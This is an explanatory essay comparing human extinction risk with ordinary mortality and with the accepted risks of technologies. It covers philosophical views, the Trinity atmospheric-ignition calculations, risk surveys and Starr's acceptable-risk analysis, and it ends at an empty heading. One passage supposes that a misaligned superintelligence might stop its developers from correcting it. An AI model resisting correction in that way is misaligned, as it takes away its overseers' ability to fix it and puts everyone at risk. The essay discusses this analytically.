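# Human extinction risk compared with ordinary mortality and technological risk

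## Individual death, technological risk and human extinction

Human extinction risk is the chance that all humans die and leave no descendants. Since the first atomic bomb, scientists, economists and philosophers have tried to assess that chance by comparing it with dangers people already face. The rise of artificial intelligence (AI) has made the comparison a practical matter. One comparison is with ordinary mortality. Everyone now alive will die under present conditions, so extinction can seem to change only when they die. Another is with the risks of new technology. People accept some danger from cars and anaesthetics because they expect them to do more good than harm.

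Comparing extinction with ordinary mortality rests on a claim about value, that extinction is everyone's ordinary death happening at once and is exactly as bad as those deaths. Comparing AI with earlier technologies rests on a claim about evidence, that AI is one more technology and technology has on balance saved lives. Writers often conflate the two claims, but neither implies the other. Someone who thinks extinction is no worse than eight billion separate deaths can still expect AI to cause it, and someone who expects AI to turn out as safe as the elevator can still hold that extinction would be worse than any number of ordinary deaths.

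### The claim about value

The blogger Decker gives the bluntest version in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*: "Extinction is not something special." Decker argues that everyone was going to die anyway, and extinction only changes when. Decker adds that death harms nobody once it has happened, because the dead experience nothing. But if being dead does not matter, then preventing ordinary deaths also matters much less, and preventing them is Decker's main reason for building advanced AI at substantial risk.

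The philosopher Émile Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, offers a sturdier framework that separates Going Extinct, the process in which people die, from Being Extinct, the state of affairs afterwards. In a companion article, *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025), Torres sorts opinions by where they locate the harm. On an "equivalence view", extinction is bad only so far as Going Extinct involves suffering or early death. On a "further-loss view", Being Extinct can be bad as well. For example, if everyone freely decided to have no children, nobody would suffer or die early, so a holder of the equivalence view would see nothing bad, while a holder of a further-loss view might see a calamity. Torres takes the equivalence view and still regards the killing of everyone as very bad. The view therefore doesn't justify complacency,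 since killing everyone would end roughly eight billion lives, the highest toll a disaster could have today.

Much of this disagreement is about whose lives count. Someone with a person-affecting view judges an outcome by how it affects people who exist now or will exist whatever anyone chooses, while someone with an impersonal view also counts lives that would exist only under some choices. The person-affecting view makes the claim about value easy to accept, though the two do not match exactly. Torres's list of further losses includes the abandonment of projects that span generations, such as a complete scientific theory of the universe, and a person could regret that without giving any weight to the unborn.

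"Extinction" means that all humans die and leave no descendants, but writers disagree about who counts as a descendant. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses the narrow sense, in which every living member of *Homo sapiens* has disappeared. Torres points out that many futurists count any successors as humanity, including non-biological ones, so our species could vanish without "human extinction" having occurred. Similarly, Barnett (2026) argues in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* that AI systems that destroyed humanity would presumably go on to build their own civilization, so the loss to weigh is the eight billion people now alive and not the whole future of intelligent life. This argument treats the AI systems that killed humanity as its heirs, and a reader who cares about humans in particular has little reason to accept it.

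Existential catastrophe covers extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential, such as lasting disempowerment, in which people survive but no longer have a say in where civilization goes. The loss must be permanent, so, as Sienicki and Sienicki explain, a civilization-scale disaster is not existential if humans survive, enough capacity remains to rebuild, and people keep or can regain control of their affairs. Disempowerment need not kill anyone, so a comparison with ordinary deaths cannot measure it.

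### The claim about evidence

Technology has a good record. World life expectancy at birth reached 73.3 years in 2024, up 8.4 years since 1995, according to the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024). Barnett attributes such gains to trial and error, which means managing risk by trying a technology, observing the harm and adjusting. Planes, cars, elevators and anaesthesia became safer because people used them at scale, saw what went wrong and fixed it in later versions. On Barnett's account, halting development would mostly have interrupted these fixes.

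Trial and error depends on corrective capacity, which is humanity's ability to survive a mistake, notice it, and then reverse or repair it. An air crash kills the passengers, but investigators, the manufacturer and the regulator survive and have reasons to prevent the next one. Barnett thinks AI fits this pattern and cites language models, which in recent years have become better at doing what users want and at following their safety guidelines.

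Critics of the claim mostly have stronger systems in mind. Transformative AI would affect society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, and superintelligence would far exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The standard worry about both is misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Developers can patch a misaligned chatbot, but a misaligned superintelligence might be able to stop them, and then the method that made elevators safe would no longer work.

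A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety for extinction than for other accidents. Growiec and Prettner (2025) observe in *The Paradox of Doom* that people dismiss extinction risks because none has ever materialized. People could reason the same way even if the true risk were high, because no one would survive an extinction to record it.

### Hazards and life expectancy

Comparing the two kinds of death takes a little arithmetic. The mortality hazard, *m*, is the chance per year that a living person dies. Suppose it stays constant, and call remaining life expectancy *L*. A person lives through the current year (counting the year of death as a whole one) and then, with probability 1 − *m*, stands exactly where they stood before, with *L* years to expect. So

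$$L = 1 + (1-m)L, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad L = \frac{1}{m}.$$

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses this formula to estimate how long people would live if medicine kept them as healthy as the young. In developed countries, healthy people in their early twenties die at a rate of about 0.07 percent a year. If that rate held for life, life expectancy would be 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. For people today, Bostrom assumes an average of 40 remaining years, which corresponds to a constant annual risk of death of 2.5 percent. The constant rate is a simplification, since the actual risk rises steeply with age.

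The extinction hazard, *M*, is the chance per year that all humans die together. A person survives a year with probability (1 − *M*)(1 − *m*), because they must escape both this hazard and the individual hazard of death, *m*. The combined hazard is therefore *M* + *m* − *Mm*, as in Growiec and Prettner's model. If *m* is 2.5 percent, adding an extinction hazard of 0.1 percent lowers life expectancy from 40 years to about 38.5. A purely selfish person has no reason to care which hazard caused the loss, because both shorten life in the same way.

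The symmetry no longer holds for anyone who cares about a family, a nation or the species, because births replace ordinary deaths. *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023) puts the figures for 2025 at 132 million births and 63 million deaths. A large population that keeps replacing its dead can expect to last about 1/*M* years, or 1,000 years in this example, whatever the value of *m*. Growiec and Prettner attribute the species' survival to the "asynchronicity of human deaths", meaning that people die at different times and others take over.

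### From a chance of extinction to a number of deaths

Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* (2026), which tabulates the UN series, lists 170,930 deaths a day for 2024, or 62.4 million in the year. That is about 0.76 percent of the population of 8.2 billion. The 2024 figure is a projection because the UN's estimates stop at 2023. The projection for 2026 is 174,349 deaths a day.

A chance *p* of extinction in a population of *N* people means *pN* expected deaths. Setting that equal to one year's ordinary deaths, *D*, gives

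$$p = \frac{D}{N} = \frac{62.4\ \text{million}}{8.2\ \text{billion}} \approx 0.0076.$$

So a single 0.76 percent chance of extinction carries the same expected number of deaths as one ordinary year.

Estimates of AI risk are well above that. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) analyses a survey in which 1,321 AI researchers gave the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5 percent, which converts to 410 million expected deaths, or six and a half years of ordinary mortality. The mean was 16.2 percent, or about 21 years' worth. These conversions are too high by an unknown amount, because the question also covered disempowerment, which people might survive. The spread of answers matters more. The middle 90 percent ran from 0 to 70 percent,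 or from no expected deaths to 5.7 billion, and more precise mortality figures would not resolve that disagreement.

The 0.76 percent figure is a crude death rate, which, as Our World in Data's *Death rate* (2024) notes, takes no account of a population's age structure. Humanity is still fairly young, so a small share of people are at the ages when most deaths occur. This is why putting 0.76 percent into the formula for life expectancy gives about 131 years, although people live to 73. The rate will rise as the population ages. The UN series tabulated by Statistics Times reaches 123 million deaths a year in 2100, or 1.2 percent of the population, and a year of ordinary deaths will then match a 1.2 percent chance of extinction.

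The conversion also counts deaths and ignores how many years of life each one takes away. Extinction would take some 40 years from the average person and far more from small children, while ordinary death falls disproportionately on the old. So, measured in years of life at today's longevity, a 0.76 percent chance of extinction is worse than a year of ordinary mortality. Proponents of fast AI development can reply that if AI would soon give everyone Bostrom's 1,400 years, a person of 85 who dies just before that happens loses nearly as much as a person of 20, and counting deaths becomes fair again. But they would be assuming the medical success that this reply helps to argue for.

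Four further things drop out of the arithmetic:

1. The deaths are simultaneous, so the real toll is either zero or everyone, never the 410 million of the average, and there are no survivors to carry anything on.
2. No births follow, although the UN series projects about 9.4 billion of them between 2026 and 2100, more than the number of people now alive.
3. No one remains to learn from the error, whereas an ordinary death can teach doctors or engineers how to prevent the next.
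4. Many of the people who bear the risk never agreed to it.

Decker answers the question of consent by claiming that everyone now alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality. Decker cites no survey, and Bostrom, who compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, gives a reason to doubt that people would agree on when to take the risk. The old and the sick have little to lose by hurrying, but the young and healthy can wait while the technology becomes safer, so any date will be too late for some people and too dangerous for others.

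### How the answer changes the acceptable risk

These comparisons affect how much AI risk looks acceptable in exchange for medical and economic gains. If we assume, generously, that advanced AI would end all ordinary death on arrival, and that delay makes it safer, then counting only expected deaths, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of extinction by more than 0.76 percentage points. Barnett's own examples are consistent with this threshold. Barnett would accept a one-year delay for a cut of ten percentage points, which would avoid 820 million expected deaths while about 62 million people died during the delay. Barnett would refuse a ten-year delay for a cut of one point, because nearly a billion people would die in the meantime. That number is high for a decade starting now, since the UN series has about 685 million deaths from all causes between 2026 and 2035. But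 685 million is still more than eight times the 82 million expected deaths avoided, so Barnett's conclusion holds if the assumptions are right.

Advanced AI may cure only some diseases, or take decades to do it. It would then save fewer people each year, and a smaller cut in extinction risk would justify delaying it. But delay would also postpone the economic gains Barnett expects, so the cut in risk would have to be larger to make up for them. Barnett thinks AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and doubts that delay would reduce the risk much, on the view that people learn to make AI safe by using it. If that is right, delay would achieve almost nothing. However, use is a poor way to discover mistakes with advanced AI if those mistakes can't be repaired.

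The claim about value directly affects how much a delay must reduce the risk of extinction to be justified. If the loss of each of the 9.4 billion people due to be born by 2100 counts as equal to a death, the toll of extinction rises from 8.2 billion lives to 17.6 billion, and the reduction needed to justify a year's delay falls from 0.76 percentage points to about 0.35. Two people might therefore agree on every medical forecast, and agree that a year's delay would lower the risk by half a percentage point, yet the one who counted future people would wait and the one who didn't would go ahead.

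## 1945 to 1984: is extinction worse than the deaths it contains?

The Manhattan Project physicists who built the first atomic bomb had to consider whether testing it could kill everyone on Earth. They correctly concluded that it would not. But they also had to consider how small that chance must be for a test to be acceptable, which depends on whether extinction is worse than the deaths it contains.

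### Could a bomb ignite the air?

At a small meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller asked what an atomic explosion would do to the air around it. Two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If that energy made nearby air hot enough to fuse more nitrogen, the reaction might spread through the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became director of the Los Alamos laboratory, thought this a terrible possibility and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, later head of the project's theoretical division, studied the problem and found that igniting the atmosphere was "incredibly unlikely". *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, by the journalist Horgan, gives Bethe's account from a 1991 interview.

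The full calculation compares how fast each newly heated region gains energy from fusion with how fast it loses energy, because the reaction spreads only if the gain is larger. The main loss is radiation from electrons, which escapes easily because air is transparent. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller made this calculation in a report for Los Alamos National Laboratory in August 1946, a year after the first test, though Konopinski had done earlier versions during the war. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they chose the most dangerous assumption wherever they were unsure. For instance, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei react whenever they touch, and that each reaction releases as much energy as the most dangerous candidate reaction would.

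Even so, losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The three physicists' only concern was that the ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, became small at the most extreme temperatures. But heating enough air to those temperatures would take a bomb with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres, and the electrons in such a large ball of hot air would lose still more energy through Compton scattering. According to *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* (Yiu, 2020), fusion would return only a thousandth of the energy lost at 11 billion degrees, and a real bomb briefly reaches tens of millions of degrees.

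Bethe (1946) gave a separate argument based on stars. Nitrogen and oxygen are abundant in stars at around 20 million degrees, while the air around a bomb reaches only about a million. If these elements could burn quickly at such temperatures, the stars would have used them up. Bethe treated this only as supporting evidence, because astronomers know the temperature inside a star partly from theory. He wanted a new calculation before any test of a more powerful design. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller also called further work "highly desirable", because their argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

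Further work has since settled whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere or the ocean. In 1975 the radiation physicist Horace Dudley revived the fear that it could in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and the Lawrence Livermore laboratory reran the problem on modern computers. Batzel (1975), in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*, reports a simulated explosion of 375 megatons with fusion rates set far above the measured ones. The reactions in the air died out after adding less than 2.5 percent to the explosion's energy. A model ocean with more than 100 times the real share of deuterium, the form of hydrogen that fuses most easily, did not burn either.

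### Three in a million

The famous figure of "approximately three in one million" comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton for a magazine article in 1959. In the passage that Yiu reproduces, Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the calculated chance of vaporizing the Earth had been higher than that, and that it was slightly lower.

The second half of that is probably wrong. Buck was paraphrasing a conversation about events more than a decade old, and the physicists had calculated a ratio of energy lost to energy gained, which does not convert into a probability. Bethe told Horgan that Compton never saw the calculations, and had earlier written that Buck "completely misunderstood" Compton. Later retellings add no evidence. Dudley and Nautilus both took the figure from Buck, and Horgan's addendum misstates three in a million as one in three million, which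 is nine times smaller.

Bethe went a little too far when he replied to Dudley that ignition was never a matter of probabilities. According to Time, he had told the Senate's atomic energy committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", and a physicist can reasonably wonder whether a calculation contains a mistake even when it shows that ignition is impossible. So Compton may well have named a limit in conversation, but there is no good reason to think that anyone calculated a probability just below it.

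Suppose Compton did name that limit. The world had about 2.3 billion people in 1945, so three chances in a million amounted to about 7,000 expected deaths. The Second World War killed several times as many people on an average day. Someone who thought extinction was exactly as bad as the deaths in it would be very unlikely to have given up a weapon that might shorten the war, or keep Germany from getting the bomb first, to avoid 7,000 expected deaths. According to Buck, Compton also said that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. If Compton held these views, he thought extinction was much worse than the same number of separate deaths.

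### A separate kind of loss

Bethe thought that atomic war was an immeasurably greater danger than igniting the atmosphere. As arsenals grew, it began to seem that such a war could cause human extinction, and philosophers began asking a more general version of Compton's question.

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, held that no odds justify gambling with humanity's existence. In *Technology and Responsibility* he argued that modern technology had made possible new kinds of acts for which traditional ethics offers no precedent. His book *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) turns this into a principle of caution. A reviewer in the Claremont Review of Books explains that our power to change the world keeps growing while our power to foresee the results tends to shrink, so the existence or essence of humanity as a whole must never "be made a stake in the hazards of action". *A Reading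 of the conception of man in Hans Jonas’ works* (2004) quotes the same idea as a command to act so that the effects are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life".

Jonas held that a person may gamble with their own life, but that humanity has no right to gamble with its existence. His reason is that humans are the only creatures known to be capable of moral responsibility, so if they disappeared, no one would be left who could have duties. The word "essence" extends the rule beyond extinction to futures in which people survive in a degraded condition. Because the rule is absolute, it gives no guidance when every available option carries some risk to humanity. In 1942, for example, Compton could reasonably have feared a world in which only Germany had the bomb.

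The American journalist Jonathan Schell, in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), gave a cleaner argument that extinction is its own kind of loss. Imagine a nuclear war that kills billions but leaves a few million survivors, who eventually repopulate the planet. Now imagine instead that some chemical sterilizes everyone and does no other harm. Nobody's life is a day shorter, and yet within about a century the species is gone. There are enormous numbers of deaths without extinction in the war, and extinction without a single early death in the other case, so the two losses must be distinct. A nuclear war that killed everyone would cause both. Schell called the end of the species the "second death", and what made it terrible was that it would prevent all the births still to come. (The philosopher Günther Anders had used the same phrase in the early 1960s for something else, the loss of everyone already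 dead from all memory.)

Schell also rejected the comparison with everyday danger. Ordinary risks, even large ones, leave a world in which people can go on having purposes, and extinction doesn't. He therefore treated the stake as infinite in human terms, which makes even a small chance of losing it infinitely bad. This argument proves too much, because if any chance of extinction is infinitely bad, a one percent chance is no better than a fifty percent chance, and there is no reason to reduce the risk from fifty percent to one percent.

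### Parfit's comparison

Without appealing to infinities, Derek Parfit (1984) compares three outcomes in the concluding chapter of *Reasons and Persons*: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills all of them. Everyone can agree that each outcome is worse than the one before it. Parfit expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the 99 percent war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater.

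Parfit's reason was the length of the future. The Earth will stay habitable for perhaps another billion years, and civilization is only a few thousand years old. If that whole possible history were a day, civilization so far would have lasted less than half a second. A war that killed 99 percent of people would leave survivors who could continue that history, whereas extinction would end it. In a talk, Schubert (2018) called this lost future Parfit's "key value".

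The argument has four premises:

1. The survivors would recover.
2. The future after recovery would be very long.
3. Life in that future would be good on the whole.
4. Losing good future lives makes an outcome worse, even though the people who would have lived them never exist.

A little algebra shows which premise does the most work. Let *N* be the number of people alive, and *F* the number of good lives still to come if humanity survives. Let *w* be the weight of one such future life compared with a present one, and *r* the chance that the survivors of the 99 percent war recover. Suppose for simplicity that peace makes the future certain. Going from peace to the 99 percent war then costs 0.99*N* + (1 − *r*)*wF*, and going from there to extinction costs 0.01*N* + *rwF*. The final step is the worse one when

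$$(2r-1)\,wF > 0.98N.$$

The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated in 1983 that 500 trillion people could still live on Earth, if the population stayed steady for ten million years and people lived for a century. This implies a population of 5 billion. Bostrom's later estimates are far larger. On Sagan's figure, if recovery is certain, Parfit is right as long as *w* exceeds about one hundred-thousandth, meaning that a future person matters more than about a hundred-thousandth as much as someone alive today. If *w* is zero, the length of the future makes no difference, and the last one percent of deaths matters no more than any other one percent.

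The conclusion therefore depends on the fourth premise, but the first matters more than people tend to notice. If recovery is less likely than not, the left side is zero or negative, and the step from peace to the 99 percent war is worse than the step from that war to extinction, even on Parfit's own values, because the 99 percent war would already have eliminated most of the expected future.

Parfit gave two arguments for the fourth premise. The first was the utilitarian one that more happiness is better. The second was that the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world are worth having, and extinction would end all three. The second argument should appeal to people who don't care how many people there are.

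Elsewhere in the book Parfit also attacked the person-affecting view. Suppose we adopt a policy of using up the Earth's resources. The policy will change who meets whom and so, after a century or two, who is born. The people living in the depleted world cannot complain that we made them worse off, since without our policy they would not exist. Most of us still think we did something wrong, so it seems that harm to particular people can't be the whole of ethics. This strong argument gives us a reason to prefer a happy future population to a miserable one, but it doesn't show that a happy population is better than none, as the comparison requires.

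### The case for counting only actual people

Torres graphs the disagreement with deaths along the bottom and badness up the side. Nearly everyone's line rises as more people die. When the last person dies, the line levels off on an equivalence view and jumps on a further-loss view such as Parfit's. It falls on a pro-extinctionist view, which holds that a world without people would be better. Pro-extinctionists cite human suffering or the damage people do to other species, and most, including the philosopher David Benatar, oppose killing anyone to bring about extinction.

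In *On Becoming Extinct* (2002), James Lenman points out that humanity will die out sooner or later and asks why, from a timeless and impersonal standpoint, it should matter when. If it doesn't matter how many humans there ever are, adding more generations improves nothing. Preventing extinction now would only pass the sorrows of being the last generation to a later generation, because some generation must be last.

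This looks like the argument that everyone dies anyway, applied to the species. The obvious reply is that a person who dies at 20 loses something that a person who dies at 80 does not. Lenman can answer that the extra 60 years would have been good for the person who died at 20, whereas humanity is not a person and gains nothing from lasting longer. That seems right, but it meets the objection only if the number of good lives doesn't matter in itself, which Parfit's utilitarian denies. Lenman still thought people have good reason to want their children and communities to continue, but he held that this reason comes from their own place in history.

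Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reached a similar conclusion through contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. In *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017), Finneron-Burns considered four possible complaints: that extinction would prevent future people from existing, destroy intelligent life and civilization, bring pain and early death, and cause psychological distress. Finneron-Burns accepted only the last two, because people who never exist cannot reject anything and no individual has a complaint about the loss of civilization in itself. On this view, an extinction with no unwanted effects on living people would not be wrong.

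Some contractualists judge a risk by the chance of harm each person faces. For them, a one percent chance of extinction and an independent one percent chance of death for each person give everyone an equally strong complaint. This view comes about as close as any moral theory to treating extinction as ordinary mortality. But contractualism is a theory of what people owe each other, so someone could accept it and still think that a voluntary, painless extinction would be very regrettable.

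### Successors and the value of humanity

Two philosophers have tried to explain why extinction matters without counting happy future lives. Samuel Scheffler, in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), asks you to imagine that you will live a normal lifespan but the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after you die. That would cut short the lives of everyone who outlived you, so he also uses the premise of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humans have become infertile and nobody dies early. Scheffler expects that many people would lose heart in either case. A researcher working on a cancer treatment that is decades away would have no reason to continue, and even music and friendship might seem less worthwhile.

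Scheffler contrasts this with how people respond to knowing that everyone now alive will die. They carry on with their work, but would lose the will to if they thought nobody would come after them. In this respect, the existence of strangers not yet born matters more to us than our own survival. Growiec and Prettner draw a related distinction in their economic model, where having children can offset some of the impatience caused by personal mortality but none of that caused by the risk of extinction.

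One weakness of the claim about despair is that if everyone died suddenly, no one would have time to find life pointless. Scheffler's further argument, that valuing something partly means wanting it to last, avoids this problem. People who love music want there to be music after them, and extinction defeats that wish whether or not they see it coming. The claim about despair is also a guess about psychology, and people might adapt to a childless world better than Scheffler expects.

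Johann Frick argues in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017) that humanity itself has final value, meaning it is worth preserving for its own sake, as a language or an animal species may be. Someone who wants tigers to survive doesn't usually want as many tigers as possible. Likewise, Frick can hold that we have a reason to prevent extinction but no reason to create extra people merely because they would be happy. In the inequality above, this amounts to replacing *wF*, which grows with every future life, with a fixed amount for humanity's survival.

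Many people will find this closer to what they believe. On Frick's account, killing the last one percent destroys something the first 99 percent of deaths did not, but the account doesn't establish whether that fixed amount is worth four billion lives or four thousand. A government deciding how much risk to accept would want to know its size.

### What people say when asked

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's guess about what most people think. They asked participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. They used 80 percent instead of Parfit's 99 to make recovery more believable. Participants who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second or between the second and third.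 Randomly assigned groups saw different versions of the question. In one version, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe sterilized people instead of killing them. A third added a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, and a fourth described a long and wonderful future for humanity if it survived.

The table gives the percentage of participants who thought the step from 80 percent dying to everyone dying was the greater one, counting only those who ranked the outcomes as expected.

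| Version of the question | British sample (1,251 people) | US sample (855) | Oxford students (196) | People devoted to reducing existential risk (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| Zebras | 44 | 35 | not asked | not asked |
| Sterilization | 47 | 29 | not asked | not asked |
| Long-term reminder | 50 | 39 | not asked | not asked |
| Wonderful future | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

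Parfit guessed right about the public. The psychologists think this is because people focus on the immediate suffering and neglect the future, and the jump after a one-paragraph reminder supports them. The reminder may have hinted at the expected answer, though, since it explicitly told participants that extinction leaves no future for humanity.

The sterilization version is nearly Schell's thought experiment, and it fits the explanation less well. Although nobody dies early in it, more than half of the British participants and about seven in ten of the Americans thought sterilizing the first 80 percent was the bigger step. In the American sample, the difference from the plain version was too small to rule out chance. Perhaps participants were thinking of the harm to living people who wanted children and could no longer have them.

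The wonderful-future version is the most useful for Parfit's argument because it assumes the first three premises, that humanity recovers, lasts a very long time and is much happier than today. Most people then agree with Parfit, which suggests that much of the public's resistance comes from doubts about the future or from not thinking about it. But they may not all accept the utilitarian version of the fourth premise. Participants also read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, which could persuade someone who agrees with Frick. When Schubert and colleagues asked 183 other Americans whether an additional happy person makes the world better, the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, barely above the midpoint.

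More recent surveys suggest that the public thinks extinction is bad for reasons beyond the deaths. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that between 66 and 70 percent of American and Chinese respondents thought extinction within a century would be bad. The reasons Americans endorsed most strongly included the pain of those who die, the loss of all human progress, and a duty to protect future generations.

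Even so, respondents did not want extinction prevention to come before everything else. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 percent, and thought it would have to reach 30 percent before prevention became society's highest priority. In a separate experiment, Coleman and colleagues first asked some participants about a threat to a city of one million. This lowered the median chance they required for humanity as a whole from 20 percent to 9.5 percent, but did not make them any more inclined to favour extinction prevention over healthcare or education. The 30 percent threshold is 100,000 times the limit that Buck attributed to Compton, but Compton was deciding whether to stop one project, while the respondents were deciding what should outrank every other public need.

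## 1969 to 1990: ordinary death rates as a yardstick for new technology

Builders of nuclear power stations in the 1960s faced a milder version of Compton's problem. A reactor could not kill everyone, but a bad accident might kill thousands, and somebody had to decide how small the chance of such an accident should be. In 1969 Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, suggested in the journal *Science* that accident statistics could help, because they show which risks people already accept and what they get in return.

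### Starr's method

Starr assumed that society finds an acceptable balance between a technology's benefits and harms through trial, error and later correction, until the death rate settles at a level most people tolerate. A stable death rate would then reveal an unwritten preference. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, point out that the method also requires these preferences to last, because otherwise they could not guide later decisions.

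Starr proceeded as follows:

1. He divided the deaths from each activity by the number of hours people spent exposed to it.
2. He put the benefit into dollars per person per year. For electricity, he estimated how much national income would fall without it, and got about $1,000 a head.
3. He separated voluntary activities, such as hunting and smoking, from involuntary ones. The involuntary group had four members: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards.
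4. He compared the results with the death rate from disease, a risk that everyone runs all the time.

About 1 percent of Americans died each year in the late 1960s, most of them from disease. A year has 8,760 hours, so the death rate from disease was roughly one per million hours of life. Physics Today (1970) gave a rate of 0.95 deaths per million hours for riding in a private car. The risk of dying during an hour in a car was therefore about the same as the average hourly risk of dying from disease.

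Starr thought that as driving became safer over the century, more people drove, until nearly everyone did and the risk levelled off just below that of disease. He took this level to be society's real judgement about how much danger car travel was worth, and suggested that the risk from disease serves as a psychological yardstick for other risks. He also found that the Vietnam War's risk to society as a whole was similar to that of disease.

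His other two findings were more precise. People seemed to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones, and the risk they accepted, *R*, seemed to rise with roughly the third power of the benefit, *B*:

$$R \propto B^3.$$

So if one technology is twice as beneficial as another, people would tolerate eight times as much danger from it.

### The same data, analysed again

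Otway and Cohen repeated the analysis on Starr's data, and the cube law did not hold. Part of the evidence for it was that miners in more dangerous jobs earned more, but most of a miner's wage pays for the work rather than the danger. When Otway and Cohen subtracted $2.00 an hour, about what American coal miners earned for basic work in 1967, the remaining danger pay rose in a straight line with the risk.

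Otway and Cohen then fitted curves to the other activities. They left out natural hazards because these have no benefit and Starr had placed them at an arbitrary point on the benefit scale. That reduced the involuntary group to three data points.

| Data | Power of benefit that fits | Accepted risk when the benefit doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Starr's rule | 3 | 8 times as high |
| Miners' danger money | 1 | 2 times as high |
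| Voluntary activities | 1.8 | 3.5 times as high |
| Involuntary activities | 6 | 64 times as high |

The sixth power is not credible either, because moving one of the three points would change it completely. The curves for voluntary and involuntary activities also cross, so the data do not support a ratio of 1,000, or any other fixed ratio, between them.

The benefits were just as uncertain. Otway and Cohen noted that the whole American electricity, gas and sanitation industry produced about $25 billion a year, or a little over $100 per person. Starr's figure for electricity alone was ten times as large, and neither number is obviously the right one. If acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit, cutting the benefit by a factor of ten cuts the acceptable risk by a factor of 1,000, which is as large as the gap Starr reported between voluntary and involuntary risks.

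Otway and Cohen also had a simpler explanation for the spread of cars. Car use grew sevenfold while disposable income grew about fourfold, so perhaps people drove more because they could afford to. If so, the death rate on the roads may have ended up near the disease rate by chance. Otway and Cohen still accepted that people take bigger risks for bigger perceived benefits, but they doubted that any simple formula describes the relationship.

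### Four deaths a year per power station

The geneticist Joshua Lederberg attacked the comparison with nuclear power in a newspaper column in January 1970. Starr had counted four deaths a year for each conventional power station of a million kilowatts. If a nuclear accident caused ten fatal cancers, a nuclear plant could have one every two and a half years and be no deadlier than a conventional plant. The owners would need accidents to be rarer than that to protect their investment, because a plant has to run for about 30 years to be worth building.

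Lederberg thought these were the wrong questions, partly because scientists could not say whether the fallout would cause five cancers or 500. Under the rule of four deaths a year, the tolerable interval between accidents could therefore be anywhere from 15 months to 125 years. The count also left out genetic mutations and injuries to fetuses. Lederberg could pay for safer wiring to reduce his own risk of electrocution, but he had no comparable way to buy safety from a reactor accident and was "not sure where I could emigrate".

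Starr replied in a letter (1970) that he had only tried to describe the balances society had struck, not to advocate nuclear power. His example was meant to show that protecting an expensive plant may require more safety than the public demands. He agreed with Lederberg that nobody should entrust the future to optimists, and added that the same goes for pessimists. This is a fair defence of the article, but Otway and Cohen found that other writers were already citing its figures as "quasi-laws" of human behaviour.

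Lederberg made a deeper objection in his private *Note on Starr's analysis*. The value of an activity to someone should equal the money they pay for it plus what they think the risk costs them. Starr seemed to assume that these two costs are about equal, but Lederberg saw no logical reason why they should be. He granted that if a risk can rise and fall without affecting what people pay, they probably don't regard the risk as a much larger cost than the money.

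### Asking people instead

In 1978 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues directly asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organization, to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and to judge how much risk would be acceptable from each.

Starr supposed that society had already reached an acceptable balance between risks and benefits. If he was right, people should find most current risks tolerable, and the riskier technologies should be the more beneficial ones. The participants thought most of the risks were too high and saw little relationship between current risks and benefits. Only the levels of risk they called acceptable rose with benefit, so they agreed with Starr that a greater benefit justifies a greater risk, but not that society had already reached that balance.

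Participants also rated each risk on nine qualities, including whether people take it voluntarily, whether they dread it, and whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers. These ratings reduced to two dimensions: broadly, how new, involuntary and poorly understood a risk was, and how dreadful and deadly it would be if something went wrong. Together, the two dimensions predicted how much risk participants would accept for a given benefit. Nuclear power scored high on both, although cars killed far more people.

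Seventy-six members of one organization can't represent a country, and an engineer might reasonably dismiss dread as a bias. Catastrophic potential is harder to dismiss. A thousand deaths may destroy a small town if they all happen there, but not if they are spread across the country. Starr's measure, deaths per hour of exposure, is the same in both cases.

### Reactors and meteorites

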